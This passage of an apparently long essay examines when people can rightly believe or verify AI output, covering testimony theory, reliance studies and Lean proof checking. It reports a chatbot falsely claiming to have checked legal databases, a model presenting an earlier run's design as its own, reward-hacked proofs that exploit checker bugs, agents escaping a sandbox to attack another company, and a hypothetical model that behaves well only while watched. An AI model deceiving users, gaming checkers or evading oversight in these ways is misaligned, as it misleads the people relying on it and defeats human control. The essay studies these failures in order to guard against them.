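4. Output that isn't testimony gives nobody a reason for belief unless a person vouches for it.
5. Therefore, a machine's output can justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

They present this as a companion to the responsibility gap. They point out that much of what people fear a machine might do consists of telling people things. A weapon that chooses its own targets alarms many people, but software that only lists targets would be no better if soldiers routinely attacked everything on the list.

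The claim that people are answerable for what they assert comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. In his account, someone who says that an object is made of copper is committed to other claims, such as that it conducts electricity, and gives up the right to say that it is made of aluminium. Assertions also commit people to actions. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces "The house is on fire", but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child has said the sentence without understanding it.

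This is a good description of adults who speak seriously, but it may be too strict as a condition on all testimony. If a three-year-old says that the dog has been sick on the carpet, her parents will probably believe her, although they wouldn't hold her morally responsible if she were wrong. Other philosophers have proposed different conditions. According to Iizuka, Billy Wheeler requires only that a testifier be able to deceive or withhold information, and Jennifer Lackey thinks a hearer can gain knowledge from a reliable statement even if the speaker lacks that knowledge.

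Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot answer for their acts because we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse. In their view, we tell remorse from mere irritation by a person's face and voice, and they ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They accept that this argument is controversial, but say that any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents would serve them equally well. Their premise that machines cannot answer for their acts is therefore about as strong as the general case against AI agency.

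They support it partly by observing that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop when a light turned red. That remark is now dated, because self-driving cars stop at red lights and many AI agents in 2026 act on the text they generate. But a car that drives through a red light still can't feel sorry or pay a fine, so connecting words to actions doesn't by itself make a machine answerable.

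The weakest step is the claim that AI output gives nobody a reason for belief until a person vouches for it. Brandom's own example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red counts against this. The parrot makes no claim, but Brandom allows that anyone who knows about its training can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as they could from a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output resembles the squawk, and they concede that it may be enough that a person of sound judgement has observed a machine to be reliable over time.

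If a record of reliability is enough to make an output worth believing, as that concession allows, then the person's acceptance of responsibility serves a different purpose. When a developer guarantees a bad drug-interaction checker, pharmacists gain someone to sue, but the warnings don't become more accurate. A guarantee may still be useful evidence of reliability, since a company that has to pay for errors has a motive to look for them. But reliability doesn't depend on a guarantee, since a thermometer still measures the temperature after its maker has gone bankrupt.

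Sparrow and Flenady are more convincing about what happens when people pass on a machine's output. If a pharmacist tells a doctor that a prescription is safe and the doctor challenges her, "the machine said so" might excuse her, but it doesn't justify the claim. To justify it, she needs reasons to think the machine is reliable. They also warn that an employer may hold an employee responsible for output the employee can't assess, which would be unfair to the employee and do little to protect patients.

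The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) makes a related complaint about people who publish text from a large language model (LLM) as if they had written it. Readers want a writer to stake some reputation on a claim and to take follow-up questions about it. The essay adds that generated text wouldn't be the publisher's testimony even if language models had minds. The complaint is a good reason to say where a text came from, but it doesn't show that the text is false or that nobody could learn from it.

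### Learning from a source that cannot testify

A user might therefore treat a chatbot as an instrument. The philosopher Ernest Sosa holds that a belief based on an instrument is justified if the instrument is reliable in the circumstances and the user has good reason to assume so, such as having seen it work many times or heard from others that it does. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller objected that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so no clock could justify a belief about the time. Iizuka answers that people who look at a clock showing 1:55 and 6 seconds normally believe only that it's about 1:55, and a slightly inaccurate clock can support that belief.

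Iizuka argues that users need an instrument to be stable. Someone who knows that a clock always runs ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time, but a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless to everyone.

People can treat language in the same way. According to a famous story that may not be true, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares shortly before the Great Depression because a shoeshine boy had advised him to buy. He reasoned that if even shoeshine boys were buying, prices would soon fall. Kennedy learned from the boy's remark without believing the boy, much like the listener in Anscombe's example. Similarly, when ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered the technical term "defeat" with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A translator who knew this could substitute the right word.

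Iizuka concludes that whether a belief is instrument-based depends on how the user treats the source. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer at face value treats the chatbot as a testifier, and someone who reads the answer as a symptom treats it as an instrument. Reading a friend's words as symptoms would be rude, but few people think it is rude to do this with a chatbot. Treating a chatbot as an instrument is difficult, though, because chatbots are often unstable. Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that developers adjust them between conversations, so what a user has learned about a chatbot's habits may stop being true without notice.

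Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a different explanation of how people learn from chatbots. Many theories of language imply that a chatbot's output has no meaning, because nobody intended to communicate anything by it. Mallory accepts this, but says that users engage in make-believe in which the output does have a meaning. Make-believe can teach people facts. If you imagine Italy as a boot, and someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the foot, you learn where Crotone is. In the same way, a user can pretend that a chatbot is telling her that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou, and so learn what the capital is.

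Mallory calls this quasi-testimony. Users treat the output much as they would treat someone's word, although nobody has given their word. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He thought such programs could produce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary could have been playing along, as people do at the theatre. But users who play along still need a way to decide which answers to carry over into real life, and Mallory leaves that question to other work.

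Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot assert anything because they do not cooperate in conversation. In a good conversation, each speaker takes the other's aims into account and tries to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this discursive respect and thinks we owe it to anyone who shows it to us. You owe a friend an apology if you walk away while he is in the middle of a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for you, so it wasn't cooperating and therefore cannot pass on knowledge in the way people do when they assert things.

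Freiman and Miller would reply with the example of an airport loudspeaker. An employee and a computer can make the same gate announcement, and passengers learn where to go either way, so it seems arbitrary to call only one of the announcements an assertion. Almotahari can accept that passengers learn the same fact from both and still hold that they learn it in different ways, as someone might learn the time from a friend or from a clock.

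A more serious objection to Almotahari is that the missing apology may not prove so much. We may owe chatbots nothing because we can't hurt them, rather than because they fail to serve our aims. A system could be very good at working out what a user wants to know, and at answering correctly, even if no one could wrong it. Almotahari would reply that such a system lacks whatever in human cooperation creates obligations between people. That may be true, but a user who wants to know the capital of Burkina Faso doesn't need those obligations to get the answer.

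### What a hearer needs before believing

On any of these accounts, people can learn facts from a chatbot, but they still have to know when an answer is good enough to believe. Philosophers have long disagreed about when to believe human speakers. Reductionists think a hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, while anti-reductionists think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is reason for doubt. The anti-reductionist view fits much of ordinary life. For example, it seems reasonable for a tourist to follow a stranger's directions even though she knows nothing about his record.

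Reductionism, the view that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, suits AI better than it suits strangers in the street. A tourist asking for directions can presume that a local man knows his own town and has no reason to lie. If chatbots lack beliefs or sincerity, their users can't make that presumption and need evidence that the answers tend to be true. This evidence is much easier to get for a chatbot than for a stranger. A hospital can ask a chatbot a thousand test questions before any pharmacist uses it, but nobody could do this with a stranger before following his directions. The pharmacist needn't run the tests herself, since on Sosa's account she can learn from others that an instrument works. She then has to trust the testers or check each answer against a reference work, in which case she is verifying the answer rather than believing the chatbot.

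Some philosophers are more optimistic about believing chatbots without a test record. Adam Carter has argued that users can filter out the bad answers as they read. Iizuka gives a simple model of how much this could help. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's answers that are true, and let *b* be the chance that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it's true and ignoring it if it's false. The share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is then:

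*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers are true and the user judges nine out of ten correctly. Out of 100 answers, she believes 54 of the 60 true ones and 4 of the 40 false ones. About 93% of her new beliefs are therefore true, although the chatbot was a poor source. If her judgment were no better than a coin toss, only 60% of her new beliefs would be true.

Iizuka doesn't claim that real users filter this well. People learned to spot doubtful claims by dealing with other people, who may hesitate or contradict themselves when they don't know something. A chatbot's false answers may not show the same signs. The model also depends on the user being able to recognise errors in the subject she is asking about, but people often ask because they don't know the subject well enough to do that.

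### Choosing the right track record

Even a user who has good evidence about a system's reliability can be using the wrong evidence. Suppose a company sells a system that answers questions about medicines, and independent tests show that it's right 95% of the time. A tenth of the test questions concern drugs for rare childhood cancers, and on these it's right only 70% of the time. It gives every answer with the same confidence. For every 1,000 questions, the results are:

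| Subject | Questions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other medicines | 900 | 880 | 20 | About 98% |
| Childhood cancer drugs | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |

The system will be at least as accurate as the advertised 95% for a pharmacist in an ordinary high-street shop, but it will give a pharmacist on a children's cancer ward a wrong answer three times in ten, six times the advertised error rate. The 95% figure is correct, but it applies to a different mix of questions from hers. She can't tell from the system's tone that its answers to her questions are less reliable, because it sounds equally confident about aspirin and about her patients' drugs.

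The harm this does depends partly on how well she can filter the system's answers. The system is only 70% accurate on her ward, but if she is experienced enough to judge nine answers in ten correctly, about 95% of her resulting beliefs will be right by the formula. A trainee who can't tell good answers from bad will be wrong 30% of the time, even though the published figure is the same for both of them.

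She might try the system out on questions she can already answer. Magnus calls this calibration, and it works fairly well with people, because a colleague's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where yours does. It can go badly wrong with chatbots. In 2023, Magnus found that ChatGPT could answer questions about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, but often gave terrible answers about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a closely related but obscure idea. In one exchange it said that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although neither Popper nor Lewis appears in the name.

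Newer systems may well pass that test, but the problem of uneven reliability doesn't depend on it. A record on exactly the questions a user means to ask is more relevant than a broad record, but it is usually too short to give a precise estimate of accuracy. If the ward had tried the system on 20 of its own questions and got 14 right answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%. A broad record gives a more precise estimate, but for a different mix of questions. An update to the system may make either record out of date.

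### How a novice can judge an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how someone who knows little about a subject can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, signs of interest or bias, and the experts' past records. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in usefulness when the expert is an AI model.

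A novice usually can't follow all of an expert's arguments, but Goldman thought a novice comparing two experts might still notice that one answers every objection quickly and smoothly while the other struggles. This is some sign of knowledge in people but, as Magnus explains, not in chatbots. People who learn to talk like physicists generally pick up some physics, but developers train a language model on text that experts wrote, so it can imitate how experts write without having their expertise.

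Persuasion research gives a further reason to discount a model's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Champion debaters can argue either side of a question, so a system that beats them has a skill that works for false claims as well as true ones. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, published in 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The researchers had told those chatbots to persuade people, which isn't what a chatbot normally does when a pharmacist asks about a drug. Still, a novice's finding a chatbot's argument convincing is weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

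Goldman warned that agreement among experts is weak evidence if they all got their opinion from the same place, as a guru's followers do. Different chatbots have often learned from much of the same text, so agreement between them can be weak evidence too, and repeated answers from one chatbot are weaker still. In 2023, two American lawyers cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting. Many current systems can search databases and link to what they find, so users can check the answer against a source that doesn't depend on the model.

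A model has no medical degree, but outside experts can test it and publish the results, which serve as a kind of credential. These results are weaker evidence of competence than a degree. When a student passes an exam, the examiners infer that she could also have answered questions they didn't ask, because human knowledge tends to be connected. The cancer-ward example shows how that inference can fail for an AI system.

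The novice should look at the interests of the company behind a model, because the model has no salary or career to protect. The developer of the sponsored checker had a financial reason to rank one manufacturer's products first. Users can also cause bias if they prefer flattering answers and the developer trains the model to please them.

Of the ways a novice can judge an expert, checking a track record carries over best to AI. Goldman pointed out that a novice can sometimes check an expert's claim later without becoming an expert. She may not know how astronomers predict an eclipse, but she can look at the sky on the day. Similarly, someone who can't program can see whether a model's program does what she wanted. Checking later helps the pharmacist less, because a patient may take a dangerous combination of drugs and happen to come to no harm.

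A novice can check a chatbot's track record more easily than a human expert's. Iizuka notes that many people use the same chatbot and can share the errors they notice, and that users can repeat a question with small changes as often as they like. A human expert would not tolerate such repeated questioning and does not have 100 million clients who can compare answers. But the record is useful only if it covers the current version of the system and the kind of question the novice wants to ask.

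### Whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice

Researchers have tested how well people manage this. In most of the experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees what an AI system recommends, and then gives a final answer. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can tell whether the advice improved the participant's answer or made it worse.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and distinguished the trust that people report from the reliance that researchers observe. In 20 of the studies, participants answered questions about their impressions, such as their trust in the system or their confidence in their own decisions. But people may say they trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust one and use it anyway because they have no choice.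 Raees and Papangelis conclude that such answers don't show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

Observed reliance can mislead too if researchers only count how often people follow the advice or get the final answer right. Many recent studies therefore use two narrower measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** looks at cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. It measures how often the participant switched to the right answer.
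- **Relative self-reliance** looks at cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. It measures how often the participant kept the right answer.

If someone accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time, her final answers will be 90% accurate. She will score 100% on relative AI reliance because she followed all the good advice, but zero on relative self-reliance because she rejected none of the bad advice.

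Attempts to improve how people rely on AI advice have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis report benefits from making people stop and think before they accept advice, and from offering a second opinion. They found no clear effect from showing people how uncertain the AI was, or from some common kinds of explanation, and in several studies explanations made people accept more wrong advice. The studies had about 309 participants on average, but 20 of the 22 used lay people or paid online workers instead of specialists, and about a third used a simulated AI. Specialists at work, such as a cancer pharmacist with a patient waiting, might behave quite differently.

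In a 2025 experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help, and varied what came with the model's answers. Explanations made people more likely to rely on the model, whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Sources and contradictions therefore gave people something they could use to tell right answers from wrong ones.

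Steyvers and colleagues, in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, studied belief more directly by asking people how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, based on its internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the cancer ward, such wording would help only if the system's internal confidence were lower on the questions it tended to get wrong.

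## What it is to verify an AI system or its output

Someone who can check an answer doesn't have to decide whether to believe its source. Suppose a chatbot says that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone with a calculator can check this by multiplying them. The check works equally well whether the developer built the chatbot to help people or to deceive them.

Verification has four parts, all present in this example. The claim is that the chatbot has found two factors. The specification is the exact condition they must meet, that both are whole numbers greater than 1 and their product is 8,051. The checker is the calculator. The trusted base is whatever the check relies on without testing, here the calculator's circuits, the user's typing and the rules of arithmetic. A check counts as verification when confidence in the claim no longer depends on the honesty of whoever made it. If the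 chatbot says it has double-checked its sums, that is only a second claim, as when ChatGPT assured a lawyer that the court cases it had invented were real.

Many people use "verification" more loosely. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their promises, defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine, and says that few are likely to be established with certainty. Verification in this sense is a matter of degree, and so is the verifier's independence from the claimant. An examiner who reads a company's logs relies on the company less than a customer who reads its advertising, but she still has to trust that the company hasn't edited the logs.

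### Four things to verify

People who ask whether they can verify an AI system may have any of four things in mind:

| What they want to verify | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | A mathematical proof that a model wrote | The proof, and a program that checks proofs |
| A system's general behaviour | That AI agents can never get out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment | An argument that covers every possible case |
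| The process behind an output | That a model found a proof without using other people's unpublished ideas | Complete and unaltered records of what went into the model |
| A developer's statement | That a company's model has solved a famous problem | Access to whatever the statement is about |

A single output is usually the easiest to verify. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, trace this to the logical form of the claim. "This theorem has a proof" is a claim that something exists, which logicians call Σ₁, and finding one proof is enough to establish it. "This sandbox has no way out" is a Π₁ claim because it covers every possible input and every number of steps, so it can't be established by passing a finite number of tests.

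Kang and Kim give the example of OpenAI's accident of July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated a sandbox, but agents inside it combined several unknown weaknesses to escape, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Each earlier test result was still true of what that test had checked. Kang and Kim also prove that any automatic search that eventually stops will report "nothing found" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good its method for choosing what to try.

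A proof can still cover every case for a particular program. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start, holds after every step the program can take, and rules out the bad event. To prove that a lift never moves with its doors open, an engineer might show that the motor is off when the program starts, and that no instruction turns the motor on unless the doors are locked or unlocks the doors unless the motor is off. She doesn't have to check individual journeys. But her proof is about a description of the lift, and if that description omits a maintenance switch, the lift may be dangerous even though the proof is correct. In July the way out of the sandbox was its package registry, the one component with limited internet access.

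How an output can be verified depends more on the form of its claim than on its being a single output. When a chatbot tells a pharmacist that two drugs are safe together, that one sentence covers every patient who might take them, so she can't verify it the way she would check a multiplication.

Checking an output also reveals little about how it was produced. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a project that used a language model to search for controllers with machine-checked proofs, the model found the winning design from an earlier run and returned it as its own. A proof about that design would be equally valid regardless of who found it. The same limitation is central to a dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan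 Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, and checking the mathematics could not show who is right.

Outsiders may be unable to verify a developer's statement even when it concerns something easy to check. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on firm foundations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee has said it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, so other mathematicians cannot yet check it themselves.

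### A proof checked in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A school-level theorem shows how this works. It says that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is a real number no smaller than −1. In Lean the statement looks like this:

`∀ x : ℝ, -1 ≤ x → 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`

The first part says "for every real number *x*", and the arrow means "if … then". This line is the specification. A model then writes a script of instructions for building a proof, and Lean expands the script into a complete chain of logical steps. A small program at the centre of Lean, its kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules and that the last one is exactly the statement above. Here the chain might run as follows:

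1. The expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1).
2. A square is never negative, so (*x* − 1)² isn't.
3. Since *x* is at least −1, *x* + 1 isn't negative either.
4. The product of two numbers that aren't negative isn't negative.

If the model gets a step wrong, the proof assistant's kernel rejects the proof and the model can try again. Failed attempts do no harm because the kernel accepts only valid proofs. *Keel* (2026) describes a proof checker for the Linux operating system whose Lean proofs were written using Anthropic's and Google's models, yet it states, "We do not rely on the AI tools for the correctness of our proofs."

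#### Whether the statement says what it should

The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches the intended theorem. Suppose the model had written ℕ (the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on) instead of ℝ and dropped the condition about −1. In Lean, arithmetic on natural numbers never gives a negative result, so the new statement is trivially true. The kernel would accept a one-line proof of it, even though the statement doesn't cover *x* = ½.

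Longer projects have subtler versions of this problem. For example, a theorem that assumes what it is meant to prove still compiles. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026), which translated a result from quantum complexity theory into Lean, set up automatic checks for theorems whose assumptions resembled their conclusions.

A Lean proof can be valid even when the written proof it accompanies is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT the school-level theorem with a faulty proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, without mentioning the change. The theorem was true and the kernel was right to accept the Lean proof, but the written argument was still wrong.

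They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, published in September 2026 as a paper with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper controls a function's behaviour using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. Elsewhere the Lean file proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and accept that the Lean code supports the theorem itself. Hindustan Times reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. That would strengthen the case for the theorem, but the paper's own argument would still lack a machine check, and mathematicians mostly read papers for the argument.

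#### Which axioms the proof assumes

Every proof starts from axioms. Lean has three standard ones, which most mathematicians accept, but an author can add more, and anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets people compile an unfinished proof and fill the gap later. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, including the one that `sorry` introduces, so a reader should ask for that list before relying on the result.

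The reader also has to get the list from a source that the proof file cannot falsify. The audit in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* first read it from the log that Lean prints as it runs. Adversarial reviews by AI agents then showed that a proof file could print a false report into the same log. The audit had accepted a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. It now inspects the dependencies directly.

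Some shortcuts enlarge the trusted base without looking like new assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean command, `native_decide`, that settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the answer. A proof that uses it depends on the whole Lean compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`.

#### Whether the kernel is sound

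A kernel is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. Lean's kernel had several soundness failures in 2026. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, on 25 July. It was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but it exploited a kernel bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. In September Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more soundness problems, all found with adversarial testing by AI.

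An ordinary mathematician is unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but a model in training is more likely to, because it is rewarded for any proof the checker accepts, including a false one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, had passed only because of a bug in an older version of Lean. That bug was outside the kernel, which had never checked the proofs. Mathematicians can reduce the risk by running a proof through a second, independently written checker, since a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in both.

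### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. For the rest, readers have to follow the written argument or take OpenAI's word.

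The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's late-November article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A kernel catches this kind of mistake in a formal proof, but a model translating the argument into Lean might correct the sign and leave the paper uncorrected.

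Confirmation has been slower. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the majority, which have no Lean versions. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. The Lean files also need human checking. Kang and Kim note that the catalogue of these files, which includes a striking claim related to the Riemann hypothesis, is marked as unchecked.

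Some of the papers are also very hard to read. A mathematician quoted by Information Age said that if he had received one of them as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". If an unreadable paper comes with a sound Lean proof and a clear formal statement, mathematicians at least know that the theorem is true. Without a Lean proof, they have almost no reason to believe it except OpenAI's reputation.

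OpenAI had set itself a higher standard two months earlier. Its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, ran to 249 pages and came with a Lean proof of every result. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs, so readers know whom to hold accountable for errors. But a reader who wants to know only whether the theorems are true can examine the formal statements and axioms and rerun the checker.

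### Thompson's regress

The computer scientist Ken Thompson gave the classic reason to doubt that checking can ever replace trust. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust", he explained how to hide a back door in a program so that nobody could find it by reading its source code.

The trick uses the compiler, the software that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. When Thompson's altered compiler compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password. It also added both alterations to any new copy of the compiler it compiled from source, so he could then delete every trace of them from the source code. An engineer could read every line of the password program and the compiler, find nothing wrong, compile both and still get the back door. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you didn't totally create yourself.

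The general argument goes like this:

1. Every check relies on a checker and some assumptions.
2. Those are either unchecked or rest on a further check, which has its own checker and assumptions.
3. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks, and a checker that vouches for itself proves nothing.
4. Therefore, every check anyone actually makes rests on something unchecked.

On this argument, verification moves trust somewhere else but never removes it. This is true even in mathematics, where, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A stronger theory might prove it, but we would then have to trust the stronger theory.

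The argument is sound, but it shows only that something always remains unchecked, and some things are much safer to leave unchecked than others. Someone who accepts an unverified proof from a model relies on a very large program that nobody fully understands. If Lean checks the proof, she relies instead on a kernel that is small enough for people to read, that outsiders publicly try to break, and that played no part in writing the proof. The same kernel checks everyone's proofs, so inspecting it benefits all its users. David A. Wheeler showed that engineers can similarly detect Thompson's attack by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler and comparing the results. They still rely on the second compiler, but only to be free of the same hidden alterations.

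One flaw in a small shared base can undermine every proof that relies on it. Its age is also less reassuring than it was, since AI testers found in one summer several bugs that human users had missed. Still, the people who found the bugs in Lean could show them to everyone and its developers could repair them, whereas nobody can do the same for a misplaced belief in a company's good intentions.

### Two models that pass every test

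A hospital might be considering two AI models for its pharmacy. They have given the same answers in every test so far. One sincerely aims to keep patients safe and will continue to do so. The other behaves well for now, but would act differently if it controlled the hospital's drug orders with no one watching.

Passing more of the same tests can't tell the hospital which model it has. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

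odds after the tests = odds before × (chance that a sincere model passes ÷ chance that a pretender passes)

Both models are certain to pass, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. If the hospital thought at the start that there was a 10% chance its model was the pretender, it should still think so after a thousand perfect results. The tests do rule out other kinds of model. A careless one that fails one test in a hundred would have only about one chance in 23,000 of passing all thousand.

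Evidence can distinguish the two models only if we would be more likely to see it with one than with the other. Training records might help if they showed that the developer had rewarded answers for looking good to graders. So might interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, or a test that the model mistakes for real use. All of these have limits, but the two models could differ on them.

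The model's explanations are another possible source of evidence. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, imagines two programming agents that each combine conflicting versions of a file and report that they kept the newer one. One report is a true account and the other is a gloss meant to head off questions, but a reader can't tell which is which from the wording. Lumbroso wants agents to say what would have changed their decision. An agent might say that it rejected the older version because that version referred to a part of the program that no longer existed. A reviewer can look for that reference, and can also change the situation to see whether the agent's choice changes as its stated reason implies.

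This is a good way to catch an invented reason, but Lumbroso doesn't claim that it reveals what an agent computed. The pretender in the pharmacy could give accurate reasons for everything it does this year. One clear betrayal would expose it, but the other model couldn't prove that it was sincere however long it behaved well.

The sincere model in this story is trustworthy, but nobody has shown that it is. The hospital can reasonably refuse to let it order drugs unsupervised, even if that is unfair to the model. If the hospital gives the pretender that power and nothing ever goes wrong, the hospital has been lucky.

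Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust given the evidence they have. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might correctly conclude that resisting human oversight would be good, and that people might agree if they had the same evidence. Because they don't have it, Anthropic asks Claude not to resist even then. It accepts that this may sometimes mean losing a good outcome. It also doesn't treat Claude's agreement with the constitution as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on it shaped that agreement.

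The constitution therefore bases its standard on what people can know, so even a sincere model is expected to accept limits designed for one that might not be sincere. That seems right while nobody can tell the two apart. But accepting the limits doesn't help anyone tell them apart, because a model faking sincerity would also accept them for as long as it was pretending. The protection comes from people keeping the ability to watch and correct the model, which limits the damage if it is insincere.

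### Claims with no specification

In the two-model case, the hospital knows what it wants to find out. But some of what people want from a trustworthy system can't be written as a condition a checker could apply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which mostly lists ways to make claims checkable, acknowledges that not all important claims can be verified.

Good faith is the clearest example. A specification can list what a system acting in good faith would do, such as admitting mistakes and disclosing sponsors, but a system could do everything on the list for bad reasons, however long the list is. Developers can still make parts of good faith checkable. Under one convention that Lumbroso describes, an agent that reports a finished job must name whatever it did not verify. A reviewer can check whether the statement is there and accurate, but not why the agent made it.

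Judgement in new situations is hard to specify for a different reason. If the hospital could write down the right action for every case, it could put the list into an ordinary program and wouldn't need judgement. The agent that left a safety warning open against its manager's orders can't have followed a rule for that exact case, because nobody had foreseen it. Experts can review the decision afterwards and may agree that it was good, but they would be using their own judgement, and other experts might reasonably disagree.

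It is partly possible to check how an AI system will behave in the future. A proof about a fixed program covers next year's runs as well as today's, as long as the program and its surroundings still match the description in the proof. But AI developers replace their models often, and customers find uses for them that nobody planned. A hospital can confirm that the model it runs today is the version it tested, but it can't test a version that hasn't been released yet. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital will have to decide how much of the checking to repeat.

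## How much checking trust should replace

A pharmacist who verified every answer from a drug-interaction checker would gain little from having one. Sooner or later she stops verifying most of them. Some researchers think trust is just this reduction in monitoring, meaning that you spend less effort finding out whether someone has done what you expected.

### Trust as less monitoring

The idea that trust replaces checking goes back to Luhmann's view that trust reduces complexity. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, find versions of it in several definitions of trust in artificial agents. In Taddeo's account, for example, the more people trust an agent, the less effort they spend supervising it. This definition is useful because researchers can measure trust by watching what people do. They can count how often a pharmacist looks something up, without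 asking about her feelings or knowing how the software works.

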